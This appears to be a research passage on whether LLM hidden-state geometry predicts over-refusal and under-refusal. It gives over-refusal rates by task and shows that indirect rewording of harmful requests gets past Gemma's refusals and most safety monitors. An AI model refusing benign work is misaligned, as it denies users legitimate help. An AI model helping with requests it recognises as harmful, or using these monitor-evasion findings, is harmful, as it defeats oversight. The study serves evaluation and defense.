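Maskey and colleagues provide the most detailed data on request types. They placed ordinary, alarming and harmful texts inside fixed task instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into Hindi. Their first dataset has five tasks, and a later one has 12, with 3,725 prompts. The table gives the over-refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B on each task in the larger dataset except rephrasing, which has no benign requests.

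| Task | Benign requests | Over-refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 49 | 18 | 36.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 47 | 13 | 27.7% |
| Listing keywords | 645 | 155 | 24.0% |
| Replying to a message | 186 | 17 | 9.1% |
| Drafting an email or note | 186 | 12 | 6.5% |
| Continuing a passage | 186 | 11 | 5.9% |
| Labelling parts of speech | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Shuffling characters | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
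| Shuffling words | 186 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Decrypting a cipher | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Whether the model refuses depends partly on the task. The model refused to list keywords for about a quarter of the benign passages, but it almost never refused to label parts of speech. Maskey and colleagues also report that the same text can get a refusal in one task and an answer in another.

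Some of these differences may have little to do with the task itself. An alarming sentence looks like gibberish in cipher, so the model may have no reason to refuse until it starts decrypting. Refusing to continue an alarming passage can also be reasonable, because the new text might add to the harm. Maskey and colleagues classify continuing a passage and replying to a message as potentially harmful tasks.

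### Where the over-refused requests lie

For each task, Maskey and colleagues measured the distance between the centroids of the over-refused and answered requests, using the last token's hidden state. The distance within tasks was smaller than the average distance between tasks at every layer, and about half as large at layer 12. In their plots, the over-refused requests for each task, such as translation, lie among the answered requests for that task rather than gathering around the harmful requests that the model refused.

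Silhouette scores give a similar result. When Maskey and colleagues grouped requests by task, the score peaked at 0.45 in layer 12. When they split each task's requests into refused and answered ones, it peaked at only 0.17, in a later layer. A request's representation in the middle layers therefore depends much more on its task than on whether the model will refuse it.

The strong task clusters are not very surprising, since every request for a given task contains the same instruction. A probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by layer 6. Any prompts built from templates would probably form clusters like these, whether or not the model had learned anything about which tasks are benign.

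Over-refused requests could stay inside their task cluster and still be compatible with the similarity hypothesis. The hypothesis also requires over-refused translation requests to be closer to harmful requests than answered translation requests are, and a small shift towards the harmful requests within the cluster could achieve this. To check, we need to know the direction of the shift as well as its size.

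#### Two cosines for the same model

Maskey and colleagues computed two directions from the average answered benign request, one to the average over-refused request and the other to the average refused harmful request. In Llama, the cosine similarity between them is 0.41 at layer 17 in the five-task dataset, but 0.67 in the 12-task dataset.

These figures describe different mixtures of requests. All 48 over-refusals in the smaller dataset come from translation and sentiment analysis. In the larger one, 155 of the 233 come from listing keywords, a task missing from the smaller dataset. Each direction runs between averages over all the tasks, so a change in the mixture can change the cosine even if the model treats every request as before. Maskey and colleagues don't say which layer they used for the 0.67, so the layer could also differ.

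Both cosines are positive, so over-refused requests move partly in the direction of refused harmful ones. This modestly supports the hypothesis, although at the last token the shared movement could reflect the upcoming refusal rather than resemblance to harm.

#### Weaker results in two other models

Maskey and colleagues repeated the analysis in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They also computed a separate refusal direction for each task and measured how well a single best direction could capture all of these directions.

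| Model | Task silhouette | Share captured, harmful requests | Share captured, over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.454 | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.551 | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.445 | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The task clusters appear in all three models, but the evidence that over-refusal has a different direction for each task comes mainly from Llama, where the gap between the two shares is 33 percentage points. The gap is only 4 points in Qwen and 6 in Gemma. In Gemma, the average over-refusal direction is also nearly the same as the direction for harmful requests (cosine 0.90).

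#### What happens when the direction is removed

Maskey and colleagues also changed the hidden states to see which refusals would disappear. Removing the single direction for harmful requests reduced Llama's over-refusals from 55% to 25% of a test set, and its refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. A task-specific correction from *SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) eliminated the over-refusals and left refusals of harmful requests at 30%.

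The first result shows that over-refusals depend partly on the same direction as correct refusals, as we would expect from a cosine between 0 and 1. The second suggests that the rest depends on directions specific to each task. But the task-specific correction also removed more than half of the correct refusals, so it did not isolate a part of the space that affects only over-refusals. The two methods also differ in where and how strongly they act, so it is hard to attribute the gap to geometry alone.

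### Why other studies place borderline requests near harmful ones

Other studies find borderline requests close to harmful ones. On the maps by Pan and colleagues, borderline requests often lie near the border between harmful and everyday requests, and probes trained to separate those two groups classified most of them as harmful. This can be true of the same model in which over-refused requests lie near other requests for the same task, although the two findings seem to conflict. Suppose a model receives 100 benign translation requests and 100 benign requests to shuffle words, and each hidden state has only two numbers.

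| Group | Position |
|---|---|
| 40 refused translation requests | (10, 2) |
| 60 answered translation requests | (10, 0) |
| 10 refused shuffling requests | (0, 2) |
| 90 answered shuffling requests | (0, 0) |
| Harmful requests, all refused | (6, 5) |
| Everyday questions, all answered | (4, −6) |

Within each task, the refused and answered requests are 2 units apart. If we pool the tasks, the centroid of the refused requests is at (8, 2) and that of the answered requests is at (4, 0), about 4.5 units away. Most of this distance is the difference between translation and shuffling, and it appears only because the model refuses translation requests more often. Using the pooled centroids would therefore make the shift associated with refusal look more than twice as large as it is, and mostly in the wrong direction.

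**Choosing the comparison group.** The refused translation requests are 5 units from the harmful requests and 10 from the everyday questions, so comparing them with only those two groups would place them on the harmful side. Including the answered translation requests would show that the refused ones are closest to other translation requests, at only 2 units. The answered translation requests are also nearer to the harmful requests (6.4 units) than to the everyday questions (8.5), so being nearer to the harmful requests is not what makes the model refuse.

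**Choosing the layer.** Suppose that by the last layer the first number has shrunk to a tenth of its size and the second has risen by 10 for every request the model is about to refuse. The refused translation requests are now at (1, 12), the harmful requests at (0.6, 15) and the answered translation requests at (1, 0). The refused translation requests are about 3 units from the harmful requests and 12 from the answered translation requests.

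Real studies differ in all these ways. Maskey and colleagues compared requests within each task and found the clearest task clusters at layer 12. Pan and colleagues used everyday and harmful requests as their comparison groups and drew their maps from the last layer. Their borderline requests also came without task instructions, so the requests could not have formed such task clusters.

In the example, the refused translation requests are nearer to the harmful requests than the answered ones are (5 units against 6.4), so the similarity hypothesis holds throughout. If the refused translation requests had instead moved 1 unit away from the harmful ones, to (10, −1), the hypothesis would fail for translation. They would still be in their task cluster and nearer to the harmful requests (7.2 units) than to the everyday questions (7.8). Both published findings are therefore consistent with either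 case.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. A user may ask for something the model can't do, such as transcribing an audio file, or leave out information the model needs. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorts such requests, along with several kinds of harmful ones, into 11 categories and computes a refusal direction for each in Gemma-2-9B. Each direction is the difference between the average hidden states of 32 requests that call for some kind of refusal and 32 benign ones.

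The cosines between the categories' directions range from −0.06 to 0.92. Hate speech and help with crimes have nearly the same direction, while the directions for incomplete requests and a general safety category have a cosine of only 0.13. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because new samples from the same category usually give directions with cosines above 0.95. The categories form two clusters, one for safety and content policy and another for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

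Similarity to harmful requests may not predict every over-refusal. If a model refuses to translate a poem by wrongly claiming that it can't, its representation of the request may be close to those of requests that exceed its abilities and far from those of harmful ones. A score based only on harmful requests would then miss the error.

The direction for "OverRefusal-XST", one of the 11 categories, is a poor guide to over-refusal. According to the paper's appendix, it comes from comparing XSTest's unsafe questions with its safe ones, so it is another direction for harmful requests. A separate experiment used benign requests that had been refused. The direction from answered benign requests to these over-refused ones had a cosine of about 0.10 with the direction for refused harmful requests, or 0.39 when the harmful direction came from XSTest. Two over-refusal directions built from different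 datasets had a cosine of only 0.15 with each other, although one of them used just 23 refused requests.

These values are far below the 0.90 that Maskey and colleagues found in Gemma-3-4B. The gap could be due to differences in the models or the requests. Either way, an over-refusal direction from one dataset may be of little use for predicting over-refusals in another.

Adding the directions to the hidden states has more uniform effects. At a moderate strength, the safety directions made Gemma refuse 56–82% of benign test requests, compared with 38–40% for the directions in the other cluster. At the highest strength, every direction raised the rate to about 90% or more. Many different directions can therefore make a model refuse, but these results don't show which types of request it over-refuses when its hidden states are left unaltered.

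#### Harm signals for 11 categories

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, come closer to a comparison across types. They built 100 pairs of requests for each of 11 categories of harm, keeping the subject and sentence form the same within each pair. For example, one pair asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. They then computed a harmfulness direction v_c for each category and a general direction v_g from pairs across all categories, and removed the shared part:

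residual = v_c − (v_c · v_g / ‖v_g‖²) v_g.

The residual is at right angles to general harmfulness, so it contains only what is specific to the category. Park and colleagues added each residual to the hidden states of everyday requests in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded how often each model then classified the requests as harmful and how often it refused them.

Within each model, the categories whose residuals most increased judgements of harm also tended to cause the most refusals. The Spearman correlations were 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. But there were large exceptions. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence increased judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests. The residual for illegal activity increased judgements of harm by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of requests.

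The three models were very similar in which residuals made a request seem harmful (correlations of 0.89 to 0.97), but less similar in which residuals caused refusals (0.59 to 0.80). If natural over-refusals follow the same pattern, a ranking of risky subjects from one model may not apply to another.

However, these effects come from intervening on harmless requests, and natural over-refusals could follow a different pattern. Park and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. This filtering makes the directions cleaner but removes every error that the similarity hypothesis is supposed to predict.

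### Comparing benchmarks and languages

Prompts can also be grouped by benchmark. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that force a model to choose between groups of people, such as which of ten nationalities is most likely to excel at being a healthcare scammer. They took 128 prompts from this benchmark and from each of several older bias benchmarks, and measured the average cosine similarity between the prompts' hidden states and the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B. Their own questions had the highest similarity at every layer.

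The model also gave a valid answer to only 19.6% of their questions, which fits the prediction that groups closer to the refusal direction are refused more often. But Himelstein and colleagues use the cosine to measure how much refusal a benchmark provokes, without checking it against refusal rates across the benchmarks. Refusals can also take different forms. On BBQ, an older benchmark, a model can reply that the answer can't be determined. Llama-3.1-8B did so or otherwise declined on 73% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. A direction built from refusals of harmful requests might not detect that kind of response.

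Many refusals of the new questions are not over-refusals either. Declining to say which nationality makes the best scammer seems like the right response. Refusals of the neutral questions, such as those about people who drink water, are easier to call errors.

Comparisons between languages provide some evidence about under-refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that, in every model it tests, harmful and harmless requests have higher silhouette scores in English than in other languages. Yoruba does not fit the expected pattern of lower scores in languages where models are less safe. The models have poor safety in Yoruba, but its score is moderate and sometimes higher than the score for German, in which they are safer.

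A silhouette score rises when groups are compact as well as when they are far apart. Harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact cluster close to the harmless one, so the score is higher than expected from the small distance between the two clusters.

Good separation between harmful and harmless requests would not guarantee refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety study, distinguishes cases where the model represents harm too weakly from cases where it represents harm but does not refuse. Distances between harmful and harmless requests could reveal the weak representations but would miss failures to refuse when the representation is strong.

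### Scoring whole models

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, propose a single number for how well a model separates safe and unsafe material. They first combine the hidden states from all layers into a weighted average, with weights chosen to push the two groups apart. They then combine two standard measures of clustering, the Xie–Beni index (XBI) and the Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI). For two groups, these are

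XBI = W / (nD²)

CHI = (B / W) × (n − 2)

AQI = ½ × (1 / XBI) + ½ × CHI.

Here n is the number of points, D is the distance between the two centroids, and W is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its own group's centroid. B is the sum, over all points, of the squared distance from the point's group centroid to the overall centroid. A high AQI means the groups are compact and far apart.

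Borah and colleagues describe XBI as capturing local compactness and CHI as capturing global separation. But when the groups are the same size, as in their dataset, B equals nD²/4 and therefore

CHI = (n − 2)/4 × (1 / XBI).

The two parts then contain the same information, and the unscaled AQI grows with the number of requests. If D is 4 and the average squared distance to a centroid is 8, then 1/XBI is 2. The AQI is 25.5 with 100 requests and 250.5 with 1,000, even though the groups are just as far apart. Borah and colleagues rescale the results to between 0 and 1, but comparing scores from samples of different sizes would still need care.

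#### What the index has to separate

The safe half of the dataset consists of exam-style questions, such as one about the official language of Suriname, and the unsafe half comes from collections of harmful and hateful prompts. A model can separate these two groups by subject or vocabulary alone. Maruyama and Pace found that a similar task was easy for Olmo 3 7B even near the start of training, when it had learned very little. Harmfulness directions built from harmful prompts and everyday instructions separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.9. Rewording the test prompts reduced the AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8.

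The index also leaves out the requests that models are most likely to get wrong. A model could separate trivia from hate speech perfectly and still refuse every question about killing a Python process. Some inputs include a response along with the request, so the responses could account for part of the separation.

#### Does the index predict errors?

Borah and colleagues compare the AQI with two behavioural scores for versions of Llama-2-7B. For the first, G-Eval, GPT-4 rates responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The second comes from a model judge that compares responses.

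| Version | AQI | G-Eval | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on preference data | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trained with human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trained on general conversations, with no safety signal | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| First version, with attack prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

All three scores rank the models in the same order, but the last row repeats the first model with harder prompts, so there are only three models. Two unrelated scores would rank three models the same way one time in six. More importantly, neither behavioural score is an over-refusal or under-refusal rate. Refusing too much lowers a model's marks for helpfulness and refusing too little lowers its marks for harmlessness, so two models with opposite faults could get the same G-Eval score.

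In other tests the AQI and the behavioural scores diverge. After further training on ordinary conversations, one model's AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68, while its G-Eval score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Borah and colleagues interpret this as an early warning of damage that the responses do not yet show. They may be right, but they would need to show that the model later made more errors. Without that, the result is equally good evidence that separation can change a lot without much effect on behaviour.

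Making the responses more random had the reverse effect. G-Eval fell from 0.82 to 0.42, while the AQI barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.81. This stability is a weakness for predicting errors because the index did not reflect a large change in response quality, though Borah and colleagues present it as an advantage.

*DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing model safety, compares separation with under-refusal more directly. It reports a very low separation score of 1.89 for Mistral-Small-24B and treats this as a direct cause of the model's failures on the Flames benchmark, where 26.7% of attacks succeeded. One model with poor separation and poor safety is weak evidence for a causal link, since models also differ in size, training data and amount of safety training.

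Even a reliable separation score could predict only part of a model's behaviour, because it corresponds at best to the d′ of signal detection theory and does not measure c, the model's reluctance to refuse. Borah and colleagues warn that an AQI of 0.70 in one kind of model may not mean the same as 0.70 in another. No whole-model score has yet been shown to predict the rate of over-refusal or under-refusal reliably.

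### Few groups and unequal counts

The number of groups limits the precision of a correlation across them. With 11 categories, the correlation of 0.82 between judgements of harm and refusal in Qwen has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. The correlation of 0.59 between the refusal rankings of Llama and Qwen has an interval of about 0 to 0.9. Adding more requests to each category would not narrow these intervals much, because each category is a single data point.

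The error rates for each type can also be very uncertain. Llama refused none of the 30 benign requests to answer from a supplied text, but a true rate of 5% would produce that result 21% of the time. Its over-refusal rate for translation was 36.7%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 50%. That interval includes its rates for sentiment analysis and listing keywords, so we can't be sure which of these tasks has the highest rate. The rate for listing keywords is much more precise, but that task accounts for two-thirds of all over-refusals, so any pooled result mostly describes that task.

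Careless sampling can make this worse. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), which studies how attaching a blank image changes a model's refusals, began with the first requests in OR-Bench's hard subset. The file is sorted by category, so these were all about deception or harassment. A second sample, with 30 requests from each of the ten categories, showed a larger effect. The categories with the largest increases also differed between models, which is another reason to run the comparison separately for each model.

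#### From groups to single requests

A relationship between groups may not hold for the requests inside them, a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy. In the two-task example, take the first number as the score, so that every translation request gets 10 and every shuffling request gets 0. The score correctly puts the task with more over-refusals first. Across all 200 requests, its AUROC is

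[40 × (90 + 0.5 × 60) + 10 × (0.5 × 90)] / (50 × 150) = 0.70.

Within each task, however, the first number is the same for every request, so its AUROC is 0.5. The second number is 2 for every refused request and 0 for every answered one, so it separates them perfectly within both tasks. A developer could use the first number to decide which tasks to test, but would need the second to find the requests that the model refuses.

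### A test that would settle the matter

A good test would use at least 40 types of request, each with about 200 benign requests and 200 harmful ones matched in subject and form. With 40 types, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.7, compared with about −0.1 to 0.85 with 11 types. With 200 benign requests per type, an over-refusal rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

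For each benign request, the researcher would measure similarity to harmful requests at the last instruction token, using a layer and formula chosen beforehand. They would then fit a model that separates differences between types from differences within them:

log-odds of refusal = a + b × m_j + w × (s_ij − m_j).

Here s_ij is the similarity score of request i in type j, and m_j is the average score for that type. If b is positive, types that are more similar to harmful requests have more over-refusals. If w is positive, requests within a type that are more similar to harmful ones are more likely to be refused. Researchers could use the same model to test under-refusal if s_ij measured a harmful request's similarity to benign requests and the outcome was whether the language model answers. They should fit the model on some types of request and check its predictions on others, then repeat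 the test in several language models.

No published study appears to have run this test. Park and colleagues have a good starting point, since their 11 categories divide into 55 subcategories with matched pairs in each, but they would need more pairs and would have to keep the ones the model got wrong. Maskey and colleagues already have the hidden states and over-refusal rates for 11 tasks, so they could run a small pilot to check whether the tasks nearest to harmful requests have the highest rates.

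## Testing whether similarity to benign requests predicts under-refusal

A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to represent the request as harmful, or it may represent the request as harmful and answer anyway. Similarity to benign requests along the harmfulness direction should predict only the first kind of under-refusal, because in the second kind the request still lies among other harmful requests.

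*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of models that take images as well as text, uses the term "informed compliance" for cases where a model recognizes the harm in a request and helps anyway. A judge model reads each response and decides whether it shows awareness of the harm. This works when the response mentions a danger. A response that simply helps looks the same whether or not the model recognized the harm, but hidden states can still reveal the difference.

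Mixing the two kinds makes similarity look like a worse predictor than it is. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 under-refusals are unrecognised, and that a low projection on the harmfulness direction (its harm reading, for short) distinguishes them from correct refusals with an AUROC of 0.95. The other 40 have the same harm readings as the requests the model refuses, so their AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC for all 100 is then

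0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The two kinds also need different fixes. If a model doesn't represent a request as harmful, its developer has to train it to do so, or check requests with a separate system that doesn't have the same weakness. If the model already represents the request as harmful, the developer needs to link that representation to refusal. *HARC* (2026) does this with fine-tuning that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions. A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction would also catch such requests. Neither method would help much with a request the model doesn't recognise as harmful, because that request scores low on the harmfulness direction.

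### The same requests in three wordings

The best evidence on unrecognised requests comes from Karne, who took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. The versions ask for the same thing but differ in how openly they state it. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, responded eight times to each version. A version counted as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help.

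Gemma answered 340 (53%) of the indirect requests, 71 (11%) of the direct ones and 12 (2%) of the blunt ones. Qwen3-32B answered more of each type (482, 114 and 27), but the hidden-state measurements below are only for Gemma.

These results are meaningful only if the three versions make the same request. Two judge models checked every set, and two people independently checked 100. One person judged that the request stayed the same in 97% of these sets, and the other in 100%. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% for guessing. The difference between the indirect version and the other two is therefore much clearer than the difference between the direct and blunt versions.

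The answers also had to be harmful. Gemma refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version. For 297 of these requests (86%), two automatic graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also each read a sample of answers and rated an answer harmful if it gave a usable version of what the original request had asked for. One rated 198 of 198 answers harmful, and the other 194 of 200.

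The labels for refusals are less reliable. The judge model sometimes labeled a response evasive when both people thought it had complied, so Karne's refused group probably contains some answered requests. This would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are. The results also exclude 29 of the most sensitive requests, mostly about biology, because the model that prepared the versions declined to work on them.

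### Harm readings of refused and answered requests

Karne built the harmfulness direction from a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts and took the readings at the last instruction token. The unit is one standard deviation of the readings for 10,000 ordinary user prompts, so a reading of +2 is well above most of them.

| Wording | Refused requests | Average harm reading | Answered requests | Average harm reading |
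|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 307 | +3.06 | 340 | +1.22 |
| Direct | 576 | +3.86 | 71 | +1.54 |
| Blunt | 635 | +4.90 | 12 | +1.52 |

At every level, the answered requests have much lower readings than the refused ones, consistent with the under-refusal prediction, but the two groups overlap. If we assume each group's readings are normally distributed and estimate their spread from the published margins of error, the AUROC for distinguishing answered requests from refused ones is about 0.78 for the indirect wording and 0.83 for the direct wording. A low harm reading is therefore a useful but far from certain sign that Gemma will answer a harmful request.

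The average answered request, with a reading of +1.09, still looks more harmful than about 90% of ordinary prompts, but less harmful than the requests that Gemma refuses.

The refusal direction, which Karne reads at the last template token, separates the groups much better. For indirect requests, the average reading is +6.27 for refused ones and +2.51 for answered ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.96 by the same method. But hidden states at that token largely reflect the upcoming response, so this is weaker evidence that the answered requests resemble benign ones.

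### Why a detector misses the answered requests

The detector Latent Guard relies on the same harm reading. Karne set its threshold at +2.11 so that it flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts. At that threshold, it flagged 66% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 24% of those that Gemma answered.

Latent Guard caught about 203 requests that Gemma refused, so roughly seven in ten of its catches were requests that Gemma would have refused anyway. Of the requests that Gemma answered, it caught about 82 and missed about 258.

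The answered requests have lower harm readings, which is why the prediction succeeds and also why the detector fails. The reading can still help a developer who already knows which requests are harmful. Gemma answered about 71% of the indirect requests below the cutoff, compared with 53% of all indirect requests. But in a stream of unlabelled requests, a low reading usually means that the request is harmless.

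#### How a high AUROC hides the problem

Latent Guard's AUROC for telling the indirect harmful requests from ordinary prompts is 0.83. This figure combines the requests Gemma refuses, where the bell-curve estimates give an AUROC of about 0.92, with those it answers, where they give about 0.76. The weighted average of the two is 0.84, close to the reported 0.83.

Even an AUROC of 0.76 overstates how useful the detector is, because AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, including ones nobody would deploy because they flag a third of ordinary prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector catches only 24% of the answered requests.

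This is even clearer with the blunt requests. Latent Guard separates them from ordinary prompts with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.98, but it catches only two of the 12 that Gemma answers. Those 12 barely affect the AUROC because the other 635 requests outweigh them.

Loosening the threshold catches more indirect requests but also flags more ordinary prompts. Even at a cutoff that flags 10% of ordinary prompts, half of the answered indirect requests would go unflagged, compared with 14% of the refused ones.

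#### Other monitors

Karne found the same pattern in two probes on Gemma's hidden states and in four separate guard models that read only the text. The table gives the results for indirect requests, with every monitor set to a 1% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | AUROC | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
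| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |

The attention probe has a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard but catches less than half as many of the answered requests, so choosing between them by AUROC would lead to the wrong choice for this task.

The guard models have no access to Gemma's hidden states, but they too catch fewer of the requests that Gemma answers than of those it refuses. They must share some of Gemma's weaknesses, so adding more monitors may not help much. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer, and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of these. No pair of monitors missed fewer when a flag from either was enough and the pair together could flag only 1% of ordinary prompts. When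 the two monitors' scores were averaged instead, only one of 21 pairs missed fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, with 133 misses. Retraining a guard on requests like these works much better than combining existing guards.

### Are the indirect requests simply milder?

Karne argues that Gemma's answers to the indirect versions delivered what the original requests had asked for. The graders compared each answer with the original request rather than the softer wording, and they rated most of the answers harmful. This matters because if the indirect versions asked for something less dangerous, Gemma would be right to answer them, and their low harm readings would be accurate.

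At any one level, the requests Gemma answers may also be milder than those it refuses. To check this, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. The share that Gemma answered ranged from 37% for sexual content to 69% for fraud and other non-violent crime. In every category, the four text guards together caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. However, the categories are broad, so Gemma might still answer requests about petty fraud and refuse those about serious fraud. The check also covers only the guards, not Gemma's own harm readings.

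Comparing versions of the same request is a better test because it holds severity constant. Gemma refused the direct and blunt versions of 284 requests but answered the indirect versions. The harm readings for these requests fell by an average of 2.35 standard deviations from direct to indirect, while the averages in the table imply a drop of only about 0.9 for the other 363 requests. Differences in severity between requests can't explain the larger average drop among requests that switched from refusal to answer. The wording could still affect the reading and the response separately, without one causing the other.

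Part of the objection still holds. The graders knew the original request, but Gemma saw only the indirect version. People who would send the indirect version may be more likely to have a legitimate reason for asking, such as research or curiosity, than people who would send the blunt one. The answer would count as an under-refusal under a policy based only on what information the model gives out, but some of these answers might be allowed under a policy also based on who is likely to be asking. For 47 requests, at least one of the two automatic graders did not find a harmful answer. Repeating the comparison without these requests would show how much the result depends on doubtful cases.

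### Results from other models

Sets of requests with deliberately varied wording may exaggerate how well harm readings predict under-refusal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested Latent Guard's score on 410 harmful prompts from a range of existing datasets. Each of the 15 open models they used refused between 198 and 340 of the prompts.

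At the last instruction token, the score separated refused prompts from answered ones with a median AUROC of 0.71 and did better than chance in all 15 models. This supports the under-refusal prediction, though the median is lower than the 0.78 estimated for Gemma.

Much of this predictive power comes from features of a prompt that affect most models. Some harmful prompts are so easy to refuse that nearly every model refuses them. When Mishra and colleagues compared only prompts that equal shares of the other models had refused, the AUROC fell to 0.59 and was clearly above chance in only six models. The score therefore helps to find prompts that models generally answer, but it provides little information about the mistakes of a particular model. A developer could get some of the same information by checking how other models respond.

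The AUROC at the last template token was 0.90, and still 0.76 after the same adjustment. In a separate test on reworded prompts, the score at this token flagged 94% of the harmful prompts that the model refused but only 18% of those it answered. Mishra and colleagues conclude that this score mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. A detector based on such a score will usually fail when the model wrongly answers or refuses.

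These results depend on rough labels. A response counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list. In an audit of 135 responses to harmful prompts that were labelled as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used phrases not on the list. The AUROC of 0.71 may therefore reflect the difference between standard refusals and evasive responses more than real under-refusal. Karne's labels are better suited to this question because they come from a judge that checked for usable help.

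#### An apparent conflict

Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last instruction token, the harmful requests a model answers are closer to the harmful cluster. This would mean that in most under-refusals the model represents the request as harmful but answers anyway. In Karne's data, however, the answered requests have much lower harm readings than the refused ones.

Both findings can be true, because answered requests can lie nearer the harmful group and still have lower scores than the refused ones.

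Zhao and colleagues also used straightforward requests, whereas most of the requests Gemma answered were indirect. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the direct and blunt requests Gemma answered also had average readings of only about +1.5, though there were few of them.

Labelling may account for some of the difference. According to Mishra and colleagues, the labels for this comparison came from responses generated without the template tokens that normally follow a request. They repeated the procedure in 18 models and found that refusals fell mainly because the responses became incoherent. The number of harmful requests counted as answered grew three- to sixfold, but the added responses were not real answers. Some requests that seemed to show a model recognising harm and helping anyway may therefore never have received help.

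### Why an AUROC of 0.96 can come with poor precision

Under-refusals are usually rare, so a score can rank them well without identifying them reliably. *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a 2026 Dartmouth thesis by Xu, tested Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on 240 harmful requests, all altered to make refusal less likely. The model refused 226 of them and answered 14. A score based on hidden states separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.960, but its average precision was only 0.587.

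To calculate average precision, we go down the list from the highest score. Each time we reach an answered request, we note the precision, which is the share of requests so far that were answered, and then we average these values. If the only two answered requests come first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. Ranking requests at random would give about 14/240, or 0.06, in Xu's test. The result of 0.587 is about ten times that, but many refused requests still rank above some of the answered ones.

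At the threshold used in the thesis, the reported accuracy and F1 score (a combination of precision and the share of cases caught) imply the following counts:

| | Flagged as answered | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model answered | 13 | 1 |
| Model refused | 27 | 199 |

The detector caught 13 of the 14 answered requests and wrongly flagged 12% of the refused ones. Because there were 16 times as many refused requests, that 12% came to 27 false alarms. Only 13 of the 40 flagged requests, or 33%, had been answered.

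Xu attributes the low average precision to the wide scatter of the answered requests in hidden-state space. The imbalance between answered and refused requests is enough to explain most of the gap, though scatter may also contribute. If the model had answered 226 requests and refused 226, a detector with the same error rates would have flagged about 210 answered requests and 27 refused ones, for a precision of 89% with the same AUROC.

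Real use could be much less balanced than this. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and answered. Suppose also that a detector catches 24% of these and flags 1% of everything else, as Latent Guard does for indirect requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 24 and wrongly flag 999, so about one flag in 43 would be an under-refusal.

The thesis also computes its score from the first eight tokens of the response, which may already contain a refusal, so its task is easier than predicting under-refusal from the request alone. The score could help stop a harmful response early, but it doesn't show that the answered requests resembled benign ones. Xu describes prediction from the prompt alone as a difficult problem for future work. The exact figures are also uncertain because the data include only 14 answered requests, all from one small model.

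### Requests that the model recognises but answers

In Karne's data, 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered had harm readings above Latent Guard's cutoff. These look like the second kind of under-refusal, because Gemma answered them even though their readings were higher than those of 99% of ordinary prompts. With a lower cutoff that flags 10% of ordinary prompts, half of the answered requests would count as recognised. Gemma may also usually refuse some of these requests, since a request counted as answered if Gemma answered it at least once in eight attempts.

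Models can fail in this way because harmfulness and refusal are partly separate in their hidden states. A model could also represent something wrong with a request without that information affecting whether it refuses. In a causal test on one open model, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* finds that refusal responds to a narrow harm signal, while moral judgement draws on a much wider range of moral content.

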